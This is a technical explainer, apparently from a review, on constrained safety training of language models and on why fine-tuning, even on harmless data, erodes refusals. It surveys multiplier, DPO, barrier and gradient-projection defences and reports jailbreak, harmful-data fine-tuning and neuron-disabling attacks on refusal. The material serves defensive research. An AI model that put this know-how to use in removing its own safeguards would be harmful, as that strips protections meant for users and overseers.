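Engineers call this correction proportional–integral (PI) control, in which the multiplier depends on both the current violation and the accumulated total. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show that it is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian, the curved penalty that Hounie and colleagues used for limits on individual samples. With enough damping of this kind, Ramirez and colleagues solved the cosine problem at every limit they tried, whereas the ordinary updates don't converge on it. The equivalence holds only when the model takes one gradient step between multiplier updates. For other schedules, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien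 recommend using the augmented Lagrangian directly.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Oscillation arises because the model and the multiplier chase each other. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the chase by working out the multiplier first. The formula for the best distribution at a given λ, which solved the two-answer example, also gives the value of the objective at that distribution. For a limit ε on the average cost, this value is

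D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_{y∼π₀}[ exp((r − λC) / β) ] ] + λε

and it is called the dual function. Its lowest point over λ ≥ 0 is the right multiplier. In the two-answer example, D(λ) = log(½e^(2−λ) + ½) + 0.1λ, and its minimum is again at λ ≈ 4.20.

The inner average is over answers from the reference model, so a developer can estimate D from one batch of scored answers before training anything. D is also convex, so it has no false minima, and it has only one variable per constraint. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, found λ, and then trained the model once with a DPO loss, using preference labels generated from the combined score r − λC.

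The constraint in the tests was a minimum improvement in average safety score over Alpaca-7B, set at eight values between −1.4 and 5.4. The improvement predicted from the sampled answers was close to that of the trained models, which nearly met each requirement. A second version of the method needs no reward or cost model. It trains one model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, then uses their probabilities in place of the scores.

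The method relies on a formula for an ideal model that can adopt any distribution, and a trained network may learn a different distribution from the one the formula gives. The method also depends on which responses the reference model produces. If that model refuses a certain request once in 1,000 attempts, 128 samples will contain no refusal about 88% of the time, and the estimate will then leave out the safe answer.

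In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) address the first problem by updating the multiplier λ repeatedly. They start from the one-shot multiplier, train the model, measure its safety on its own answers (64 for each of 600 prompts), adjust λ and train again. Each update follows a full training run instead of a single gradient step.

The experiments compared the repeated and one-shot methods at required safety improvements of 3 to 9 points on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, again using Alpaca-7B and the Safe RLHF scoring models. The repeated method came closer to the required improvement at every target. The one-shot method tended to fall short of low targets and overshoot high ones. At similar levels of safety, the repeated method also produced more helpful models.

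It is less clear that the multiplier updates caused the gain. With a target of 9 points, the four successive models improved safety by 5.4, 11.3, 11.7 and 11.4 points, while the improvement in helpfulness fell from 11.4 to 6.9. The multiplier's step size was 0.0005, so a shortfall of 3.6 points would raise λ by only about 0.002 from its starting value of 0.823. A change that small is unlikely to double the improvement in safety, and the additional training probably explains most of it. Even after these updates, the final model overshot its target by 2.4 points.

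Zhang and colleagues also bound how far the result can be from the ideal solution. Suppose the network can match any distribution to within an error ν. When ν is small, the gaps in the main objective and in the constraint are at most proportional to √ν, so cutting ν to a quarter halves the bound. The proof assumes that each training run finds the best model for its multiplier. They prove a bound of the same order for the one-shot method, so the evidence for repeating the process comes from the experiments.

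### Constrained DPO

Safe RLHF has to train a reward model and a cost model before it trains the language model. Ordinary DPO needs neither, but it doesn't extend easily to a constraint, because annotators label which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, not which has the higher value of r − λC. The right λ also isn't known in advance.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust the multiplier λ according to the expected cost of the best model for its current value. They still need trained reward and cost models, whose scores they use to relabel the preference data. Huang and colleagues also object that this method doesn't stop λ from becoming negative, which would turn the penalty into a reward for harm.

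Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, remove the need for a cost model by rearranging the formula. They first train a model π_r with ordinary DPO on helpfulness alone. The difference between π_r and the best model for r − λC then depends only on the cost, so the harm labels are enough to train the second model. If answer a is more harmful than answer b, the loss simplifies to

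−log σ( (β/λ) · [ log(π_r(a)/π(a)) − log(π_r(b)/π(b)) ] )

Each step lowers the odds of the more harmful answer over the less harmful one, relative to the helpful-only model. In the two-answer example, the bracketed term has to equal λ. With λ = 4.20, the odds of the unsafe answer fall from e²:1 in the helpful-only model to 1:9 in the final model. Wei and colleagues prove that this loss has the same solutions as the Safe RLHF procedure of fitting both scoring models and then optimising for the same λ.

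Updating λ requires an estimate of the current model's average cost. The method computes this estimate from reference-model answers already labelled safe or unsafe, weighting each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. In the experiments, 1,024 labelled examples were enough, and the adaptive stage took less than an hour of training, starting from a model already trained with λ fixed at 2. The estimate becomes unreliable as the current model moves away from the reference model, because a few answers then receive most of the total weight.

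Their bounds on lost reward and on violation of the limit shrink as the number of multiplier updates grows, and they include the errors from limited preference data. The bounds apply to a mixture of all the models from the run, so they don't guarantee that the last model meets the limit. Using the mixture would mean picking one of the models at random to answer each prompt.

### Barriers and fixed penalties

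A log barrier makes the penalty grow without bound as the model approaches the limit from the safe side. The developer minimises

f(θ) − μ · log(ε − g(θ))

and gradually reduces μ. The barrier acts like a multiplier of μ / (ε − g), which rises automatically as the remaining room shrinks. In the two-answer example, μ = 0.1 holds the unsafe answer to a probability of 0.078, and μ = 0.01 lets it rise to 0.098. Dhillon, Shi, Teh and Smola apply log barriers to language models in *L3Ms* (2024).

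A pure barrier works only if the starting model already satisfies the constraint, because the logarithm is undefined beyond the limit. The reference model in the example violates the constraint, since it gives the unsafe answer half the time. Practical versions often replace the logarithm near the limit with a finite curve, which lets training start outside the limit but also lets the model cross it.

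In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit and colleagues drop the adaptive multiplier altogether. They maximise

J_R − λ · max(0, J_C)

where J_R is the average reward, J_C is the average cost minus the limit, and λ never changes. In the two-answer example, any λ above 4.20 gives a probability of exactly 0.10, because the penalty vanishes once the model is within the limit. An ordinary weighted sum with λ = 10 would push the probability down to 0.0003. If the reward gap grew from 2 to 3, the penalty on violations would still hold the probability at 0.10 with λ = 10. Optimisation theory calls this an exact penalty, since a large enough finite weight gives the constrained solution itself.

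If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting λ = R/δ guarantees that the best model under the penalty violates the limit by at most δ. This model must score at least as well as the best feasible model, which incurs no penalty. Its own penalty therefore can't exceed the reward it gains by breaking the limit, which is at most R, so its violation is at most R/λ = δ. The rule is cautious, since with R = 2 and δ = 0.01 it gives a weight of 200, while a little over 4.20 is enough in the example.

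The guarantee describes the best possible model, which training may not find. In the cosine problem, a penalty of 2 · max(0, sin x − 0.5) puts the lowest point at the correct solution, which no ordinary weighted sum can do. But gradient descent starting from x = 70° moves to 90°, where sin x = 1, and stays there, violating the limit. In their own experiments, Pandit and colleagues picked a moderate λ after trying several instead of using the formula, so the "certifiable" in the name applies to the theory and not to their trained models.

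Across 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred their model to Safe RLHF's in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, their model gave 106 safe answers and the Safe RLHF model gave 22, but their own cost model scored these answers. They also replaced the Safe RLHF cost model with one they trained partly on jailbreak data, so the results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

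Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints over fixed penalties, but their objection is to fixed weights on g itself, and they explicitly exempt penalties that apply only to violations. Both groups want to keep the threshold in the training objective, but they differ on whether the weight should adapt.

Pandit and colleagues argue that multiplier methods guarantee only that the limit holds on average over a training run, and that developers can't average large models. This is a fair criticism of the ordinary updates, but optimistic updates and the augmented Lagrangian are designed to make the last model converge. Ramirez and colleagues concede that these methods add settings that need tuning.

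A fixed penalty on violations works with a much wider range of weights than a weighted sum does, but the weight can still be too small. If the reward gap in the example grew to 10, the weight would have to exceed 12.2 to hold the limit, so a weight of 10 would no longer be enough. A much larger weight makes training jerky because the safety gradient jumps between zero and a very large value as the measured cost crosses the limit. Adapting the weight therefore makes more sense when the reward scale is unknown or changes, as it can when a team trains a new reward model in every round.

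### Which method to use

| Situation | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few average limits, with reward and cost models available and some safe answers from the reference model | Find the multiplier first, then train once | The trained model misses the predicted level of safety |
| The one-shot model misses its target, and the budget allows more runs | Repeat the training with an adjusted multiplier | Each adjustment costs a full run |
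| Reinforcement learning with rewards that change during the project | Alternating updates, with an optimistic correction if λ oscillates | The last model may be in the unsafe part of a cycle |
| Preference pairs and safety labels, but no scoring models | Primal-dual DPO | The cost estimate fails far from the reference model |
| Separate limits for individual samples | Augmented Lagrangian | Mislabelled samples gain too much influence |
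| A feasible starting model that should stay feasible throughout | Log barrier | Noisy estimates of g can hide a crossing |
| Rewards with a known, stable range | Fixed penalty on violations | Training settles on a model that still breaks the limit |

The one-shot method is a sensible first choice for enforcing a single average limit on a chat model. Its first stage trains no language model and predicts how much safety the main training run should deliver, so it is easy to see if the run falls short of the prediction. Reinforcement learning with alternating updates takes more compute, but the model learns from its own answers, including harmful ones that the reference model rarely gives.

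Logging λ throughout training is useful with any adaptive method. A steady value suggests that training has settled, while oscillation suggests that α is too large or that the updates need damping. If λ keeps rising, the limit may be impossible to meet, and the developer should check the threshold and the labels before training for longer.

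## Why training on one objective damages the other

A multiplier balances two objectives that depend on the same weights, but it doesn't explain how training for one damages the other. The explanation is fairly simple when the training data contain harmful examples, but researchers disagree about what happens when the data are harmless.

### Conflicting gradients

Let g be the gradient of the task loss and h the gradient of a safety loss, such as the loss on refusals of harmful requests. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg, which changes the safety loss by about −η(g · h). If the inner product g · h is negative, the step increases the safety loss, and the two gradients are said to conflict. Researchers usually report gradient conflict as a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite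 directions.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured this cosine while raising the share of harmful examples in a user's fine-tuning data:

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of task and safety gradients | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

A cosine of −0.16 is an angle of 99 degrees, just past a right angle. This is still far from what chance would produce, because two random directions in a million-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. The effect also accumulates over the 1,000 steps of the team's standard run.

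Mixing 100 safety examples into the user's data held Gemma-3-4B's harmful score to 3.1% when 5% of the user's data was harmful. When 25% was harmful, the score climbed steadily throughout training and reached 37.5%. Before each training step, SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient.

It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on benign data reduces safety. With a cosine of 0.02, each step should slightly improve safety, but most of the benign fine-tunes that Cao and colleagues studied made models clearly less safe.

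Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that safety gradients lie in a few directions while task gradients spread over many, and that the two sets of directions are often negatively correlated. A single cosine over all the weights may hide some of the conflict, because conflict in a few layers can cancel out against agreement in others. The conflict may also appear only later in training.

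### How the path can bend towards unsafe weights

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of such a delayed conflict. Fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety far more than random updates would, so its updates can't be random with respect to safety. Suppose a model has 3 billion weights and its safety depends on only 100 directions in the space of all possible changes. A random update would have, on average, one 30-millionth of its squared length in those directions. It would therefore do almost no damage, which is the paper's starting point for why one might expect harmless training to be safe.

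Their measure of damage is the average drop in the log-probability of safe answers, which is the mean of the quantity d that Entesari and Fazlyab constrain. If the starting model already gives the ideal distribution of safe answers, this average is a KL divergence. It is zero at the start and can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero. For a small change Δ in the weights,

damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

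where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to a change in each direction. Moving a distance a in a direction with curvature λ does damage of ½λa². A region is sharp if λ is large and flat if λ is small.

The theory requires three conditions. Nearly all the curvature in F must lie in a few directions, and the initial task gradient must have almost no component in them. As training proceeds, the curvature of the task loss must turn the training path towards those directions.

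To see how fast this happens, treat training as a continuous movement down the gradient, dθ/dt = −g(θ). Differentiating once more gives d²θ/dt² = Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. Early in training, therefore,

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t · g + ½t² · Hg

with g and H taken at the starting point. Let P keep only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive directions. The second condition makes Pg close to zero, which leaves ½t² · PHg. The distance moved in the sensitive directions thus grows with the square of time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. If those directions have curvature λ,

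damage ≈ ½λ · (½t² · ‖PHg‖)² = ⅛λ · ‖PHg‖² · t⁴

An example with two weights, x and s, shows the mechanism. Let the task loss be −x − ½xs and the damage to safety be 50s², which has curvature 100 along s. Both weights start at zero, where the task gradient has no component along s, so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, raising s also lowers the task loss, so s begins to grow and the damage to safety grows with it.

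| Time t | s | Damage | Cosine of task and safety gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so each doubling of the training time multiplies it by 16. If the first gradient had pointed partly along s, each doubling would have multiplied the damage by about four. Fourth-power growth can look like a sudden collapse after a period of little damage, which is how Springer and colleagues explain the abrupt failures that others have reported.

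The example also shows that measuring only at the start can miss a conflict. The safety gradient is initially zero, so there is no conflict, but by t = 0.4 the cosine is below the lowest value in the SafeGrad measurements. A correction based only on the starting gradients would change nothing here. One that recomputes both gradients at every step could detect the conflict as it develops, and Springer and colleagues accept that their objection applies only to corrections that developers don't keep updating.

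The general result is less well established than the example. It describes continuous movement down the exact gradient, whereas real training takes finite steps on small batches, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight. Any small overlap in the first gradient adds a term proportional to t, so the t² term dominates only later. The proof also has a gap near t = 0, because the error in its damage formula can be as large as a multiple of t³, which outweighs t⁴ when t is very small. The fourth-power law is therefore plausible for an intermediate stage of training, but the proof doesn't establish it for the very start.

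Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under their conditions, but the third is an assumption about the task, and they don't measure how many tasks satisfy it. Their theory is therefore consistent with some harmless tasks doing little damage, as Cao and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths.

### Testing the overlap with sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers, one weight matrix at a time, and found that a few directions did hold most of the curvature. They then computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the total change in the weights after fine-tuning. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

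| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 100 school maths problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
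| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

When training changed all the weights, the overlap score separated the bad-advice and openly harmful datasets from the benign ones. It did not clearly flag the Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety, even though they raised Llama's rating to 3.70. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, so a matrix computed from the original model would predict harm poorly.

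The experiments don't test whether the path bends. A high overlap score shows that a model had moved in sensitive directions by the end of training, but it might have moved that way from the first step. This seems quite likely for the bad-advice datasets, whose answers are harmful by design. The score also requires the final weight change, so a developer can compute it only after training, though still before testing the model's safety.

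Researchers disagree about whether safety depends on a few directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that directions which amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

### A failure at the output

Another explanation, proposed in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, is that training on harmless data leaves the model's internal signals of harm largely intact but disrupts the last layers, which turn those signals into a refusal.

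One study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both as released and after extra training on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. It then trained all the weights of each model on 100 random Alpaca examples for only 25 steps. The released Llama model's harmful score rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The Llama versions with extra safety training both started at 0% and rose to 85.7% with 256 safety examples and 59.6% with about 10,000. The Qwen models reached between 63.6% and 72.4%.

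One experiment tested whether gradient conflict was responsible for the rise in harmful scores by fine-tuning three Llama models on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The models' harmful scores still rose to between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. A second method of choosing low-conflict examples gave scores of 61.8% to 70.6%, and one of the three models had a higher harmful score than it did with random examples.

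The researchers conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not its main cause. Their result is evidence against the idea that a few unusual examples cause the damage. But they ranked the examples before fine-tuning on them, so the ranking can't rule out a conflict that develops after several steps, as in the two-weight example.

They also measured curvature for refusals and, as a comparison, for correct answers to science questions. In the original model, the sharpest direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the measured safety curvature on average and 27% of the science curvature. After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest safety curvature in one of the final layer's matrices rose 11.2-fold, while the science curvature there rose about 1.2-fold. The middle layers became flatter.

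The loss of refusals may partly explain this sharpening. The researchers computed curvature from the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, and that gradient is small when the refusal is nearly certain. For a model that either refuses, with probability p, or complies, the curvature with respect to the log-odds of refusing is (1 − p)². When p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the curvature rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a factor of 100. An 11.2-fold increase therefore doesn't by itself show that sharpening caused the failure.

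The researchers looked for more direct evidence inside the model with a logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. After harmless training, scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

They also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one (activation patching). Copying the final layer's activation at the first word of the answer restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. This figure is less informative than it looks, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores follow the final layer, so copying its output transfers nearly everything that determines the first word. The weaker effect of patching earlier layers is better evidence, because it suggests that changes in the later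 layers can override the activations copied from the safe model.

The recovery tests support the account more strongly. Ten safety examples brought the harmful score back to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 examples. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" changed no weights, yet it reduced the score from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. A fixed phrase can't teach the model which requests are dangerous. But the phrase might also make the model refuse harmless requests, which the researchers' general knowledge tests don't measure.

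*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* supports the same view, with evidence that fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss on harmful content. It concludes that training shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it.

### The limits of LoRA and flatter training

If damage comes from sharp changes near the output, restricting those changes should help. The team behind the routing account tried LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the training loss is higher and so favours flatter solutions. These are the harmful scores of the Llama models after training on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples:

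| Starting model | All weights, 100 / 5,000 | LoRA, 100 / 5,000 | ASAM, 100 / 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 75.4% / 71.2% | 2.4% / 44.8% | 63.3% / 68.5% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 85.7% / 74.8% | 24.5% / 58.8% | 77.6% / 67.3% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 59.6% / 67.6% | 11.0% / 31.2% | 42.1% / 49.4% |

LoRA prevented most of the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew. Qwen showed the same pattern at lower levels, with LoRA scores of 0.1% to 4.5% after 100 examples and 9% to 21% after 5,000. The team didn't report how well the models followed instructions like those in Alpaca, so LoRA may have preserved safety partly by learning less of the task.

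ASAM helped much less on Llama. ASAM's partial success also fits Springer and colleagues' theory, in which a flatter task loss bends the training path less, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts.

### Does an aligned model start in a sharp or a flat region?

Springer and colleagues place the aligned model in a sharp region, where a small movement in the wrong direction does a lot of damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* instead describes a model that starts flat and becomes sharp near the output during harmless training. Extra safety training made the model's largest safety curvatures about 100 times smaller across most layers. The disagreement matters because, by the damage formula, the same movement would do about 100 times less damage after that reduction.

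Some of the apparent conflict between the two results comes from what they compare. Springer and colleagues compared directions within one model and found that a few were much more sensitive than the rest. The flatness study compared one model before and after extra safety training. That training can make every direction less sensitive while a few remain much more sensitive than the rest. Springer and colleagues also tested chat models as released, and the released model appears to be the sharper baseline in the flatness study. Extra safety training also makes refusals more certain, which reduces the measured curvature for the reason given above.

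Other evidence points to a narrow region of weights in which the model stays safe. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, plotted the loss around Llama-2-7B-Chat and found a narrow, steep surface for harmful prompts and a wide, smooth one for benign prompts. As they added random noise to the weights, the model lost its safety while the general quality of its answers declined only slowly. *AsFT* describes a "narrow safety basin" in which changes along the line between unaligned and aligned weights preserve safety, while changes at right angles to that line quickly make the model harmful.

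A flat start seems to give limited protection at best. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the Llama model trained with 10,000 extra safety examples had a lower harmful score than the released model, but the equivalent Qwen model had a slightly higher one.

### How much of the damage comes from training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that others attribute to fine-tuning itself. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and varied the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The best settings reduced the harmful score from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the model's rating for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. When trained on Orca, another instruction dataset, the model gave almost no harmful answers even without this tuning.

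At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model lost its safety early and didn't recover it with further training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used this rate when training all the weights. Springer and colleagues used it for Llama and twice that rate for Qwen. The 85.7% result therefore comes from fairly aggressive training. The loss of general knowledge also suggests this. Training on the same 100 examples reduced the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

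The problem remained even with better settings. The tuned model still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 57.5% before tuning. Its score on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so some of the improvement in safety may have come from over-refusal.

### When some loss is unavoidable

Damage that depends on the learning rate or on the path through the weights is avoidable in principle. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off that remains without such damage. The analysis assumes a model flexible enough to give the ideal answers to task prompts and safe answers everywhere else. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on a safety dataset, which may only approximate the data originally used to make the model safe.

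They define the capability gap as the model's task loss minus the lowest possible task loss, and prove that

capability gap ≤ λ · Σ q(x) · KL(μ_safe(x) ‖ μ_task(x))

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. Here q(x) is the fraction of the safety data with prompt x, and μ_safe(x) and μ_task(x) are the distributions of answers to x in the safety and task datasets. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero, and the model can learn the task perfectly for any value of λ.

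The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove that any capability must be lost, but for a shared prompt the loss can be calculated directly. Suppose both datasets consist of one question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. In the task data, 90% of the responses answer the question and 10% refuse, while in the safety data 10% answer and 90% refuse. With λ = 1, the combined loss is lowest when the model answers 50% of the time. The capability gap is then 0.37, well within the bound of 1.76. With λ = 3, the model answers 30% of the time and the capability gap grows to 0.79. No value of λ closes both the capability gap and the safety gap, because a model has only one distribution of responses to a given prompt.

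By this test, most of the damage from harmless fine-tuning is unnecessary for learning the task, because customer-service questions and requests for bomb instructions are different prompts. The same goes for reasoning ability lost in safety training. But a model that could satisfy both objectives won't necessarily do so. Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the loss of safety includes a term proportional to 1/λ and others that grow as the substitute safety data differ more from the original data. With no safety term in the training loss, λ is zero and the bound no longer guarantees anything, so a model can learn the task perfectly and answer harmful requests in any way.

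Chen and colleagues also analyse training that keeps the weights within a distance r of the aligned model. The safety loss can then rise by at most L · r, where L bounds how steeply the loss changes near that model, so a steeper loss requires a smaller r to keep the same limit. They also prove that training improves performance on the task, but the proof requires r to be large enough for a full gradient step. If r is close to zero, the model can hardly learn anything.

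Chen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on Orca as a stand-in for safety data, then fine-tuned it on other datasets while keeping Orca in the penalty. The capability gap was smallest after training on code changes, which have little in common with Orca's general instructions, and larger after training on Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. The experiments tested competing instruction datasets and did not measure refusals. Alpaca's prompts are similar to Orca's but not the same, so the effect probably comes from how a model generalises between them, which the theorem does not cover.

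In actual safety training, evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning does more damage when its data resemble the safety data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that guardrails weaken more when the two are very similar. But of Kim and colleagues' three datasets, Orca was the most similar to a public safety dataset and did the least damage, although its similarity score was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can at least search the task data for prompts that have different answers in the safety data, because no training method can fully satisfy both.

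## Correcting conflicting gradients while learning a new task

Some companies let customers fine-tune a safe chat model on their own data. If the data contain harmful examples, training can undo the model's refusals, and accuracy on the customer's task may not reveal this. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B to label film reviews as positive or negative. When harmful questions and answers made up 5% of the data, the harmful score rose from 34.6% to 49.1%, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at 95.3%.

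Most defences assume the provider also has a small, trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers. They differ in how they use this set and in how well they work as the harmful share of the customer's data rises.

### Mixing in safety data

The simplest remedy is to add safety examples to the training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) added 100 to 2,000 of them to 20,000 general instructions. About 3% safety examples was enough to make LLaMA models substantially safer with little effect on standard tests. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

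Those instructions were ordinary, but a fixed number of safety examples may not be enough when customers supply harmful data. In the SafeGrad experiment where mixing failed, the same 100 safety examples had to offset 50 harmful ones when the harmful share was 5%, and 250 when it was 25%.

Lisa keeps the two kinds of data apart and alternates between them, for example with 100 steps on safety data and then 900 on the customer's data. Alternating alone helped little. With 10% harmful data, it gave a harmful score of 49.0%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues found that the weights moved a long way in each phase, so they added a penalty to both losses:

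(ρ/2) · ‖θ − θ′‖²

where θ′ is the set of weights at the last switch. With ρ = 1, the harmful score fell to 40.2% and accuracy on the reviews hardly changed.

Lisa still protected the model less as the share of harmful data grew. Its harmful score rose from 34.9% on clean data to 43.6% with 30% harmful data, compared with 53.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The starting model scored about 34%, so Lisa prevented roughly half of the increase. Using the penalty without any safety data held the score at 34.1%, but accuracy on the reviews fell to 85.0%. Some of Lisa's protection therefore comes from limiting how much the model learns.

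### Removing the part of a gradient that conflicts

Training on mixed data adds the task and safety gradients together, so a large task gradient can cancel or outweigh the safety gradient. Before adding them, gradient projection removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method as PCGrad, for networks that learn several vision or reinforcement-learning tasks at once.

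Let g be the task gradient and h the safety gradient. If g · h is negative, projection replaces g with

g′ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h

which is at right angles to h. If the gradients don't conflict, g stays as it is.

Suppose the task gradient is g = (3, 1) and the safety gradient is h = (−1, 1). A small step against a combined gradient lowers each loss in proportion to the inner product of that loss's gradient with the combined one. The plain sum is (2, 2), and its inner product with h is 0, so this step makes no progress on safety. Projecting the task gradient also happens to give (2, 2), but training then adds h to get (1, 3). The inner products are now 6 with g and 2 with h, so the step improves both objectives.

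If the task gradient doubles to (6, 2), the plain sum becomes (5, 3), which makes the model less safe. Projection gives (4, 4), and adding h gives (3, 5), which makes the same progress on safety as before. The combined step always equals g + c · h with

c = 1 − g · h / ‖h‖²

In the first case c is 2, and in the second it is 3. Projection is therefore a weighted sum in which the safety weight automatically increases as the gradients conflict more.

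Researchers differ on which gradient to correct. SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient, and PCGrad corrects both. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, choose one of the two at random whenever they conflict. These are the results in the first example:

| Gradient corrected | Combined gradient | Progress on the task | Progress on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
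| Task only | (1, 3) | 6 | 2 |
| Safety only | (2.6, 2.2) | 10 | −0.4 |
| Both | (1.6, 3.2) | 8 | 1.6 |

Gao and colleagues chose at random which gradient to correct so that training would not consistently favour either objective. But when they correct only the safety gradient, the task gradient keeps the part that opposes safety, and the training step can make the model less safe. This may be acceptable when the two objectives are equally important, but it is poorly suited to a safety constraint.

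Their experiments don't test this weakness directly, because the fine-tuning data came from ordinary tasks and contained no harmful examples. NeuronGuard mainly aims to protect against a different attack, which disables the neurons a model relies on to refuse. During training, it switches off the neurons most associated with harmful prompts and teaches the model to refuse without them. On a Llama model fine-tuned on film reviews, the attack succeeded 4% of the time with NeuronGuard and 89% without it.

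Conflicting gradients are not always harmful. A small step along their plain sum still lowers the combined loss, and Yu and colleagues argue that conflict causes problems when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. For two convex losses, they prove that PCGrad reaches either the lowest combined loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. At that point both projections are zero and training stalls, although they consider this unlikely with noisy batches. SafeGrad would drop the task gradient there and follow only the safety gradient. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse in general.

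### SafeGrad's results

SafeGrad also changes the safety loss. Training on a fixed refusal raises the probability of particular words. Yi and colleagues instead minimise

KL(π₀ ‖ π)

on the trusted prompts, where π₀ is the original safe model and π is the model in training. This compares the probabilities of every possible next token, so each example carries more information. With only 10 safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the ordinary loss on safe answers.

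The main tests used Gemma-3-4B and 1,000 training examples, with 100 safety examples for each method that needed them. The table gives harmful scores after training on film reviews with different harmful shares:

| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% |
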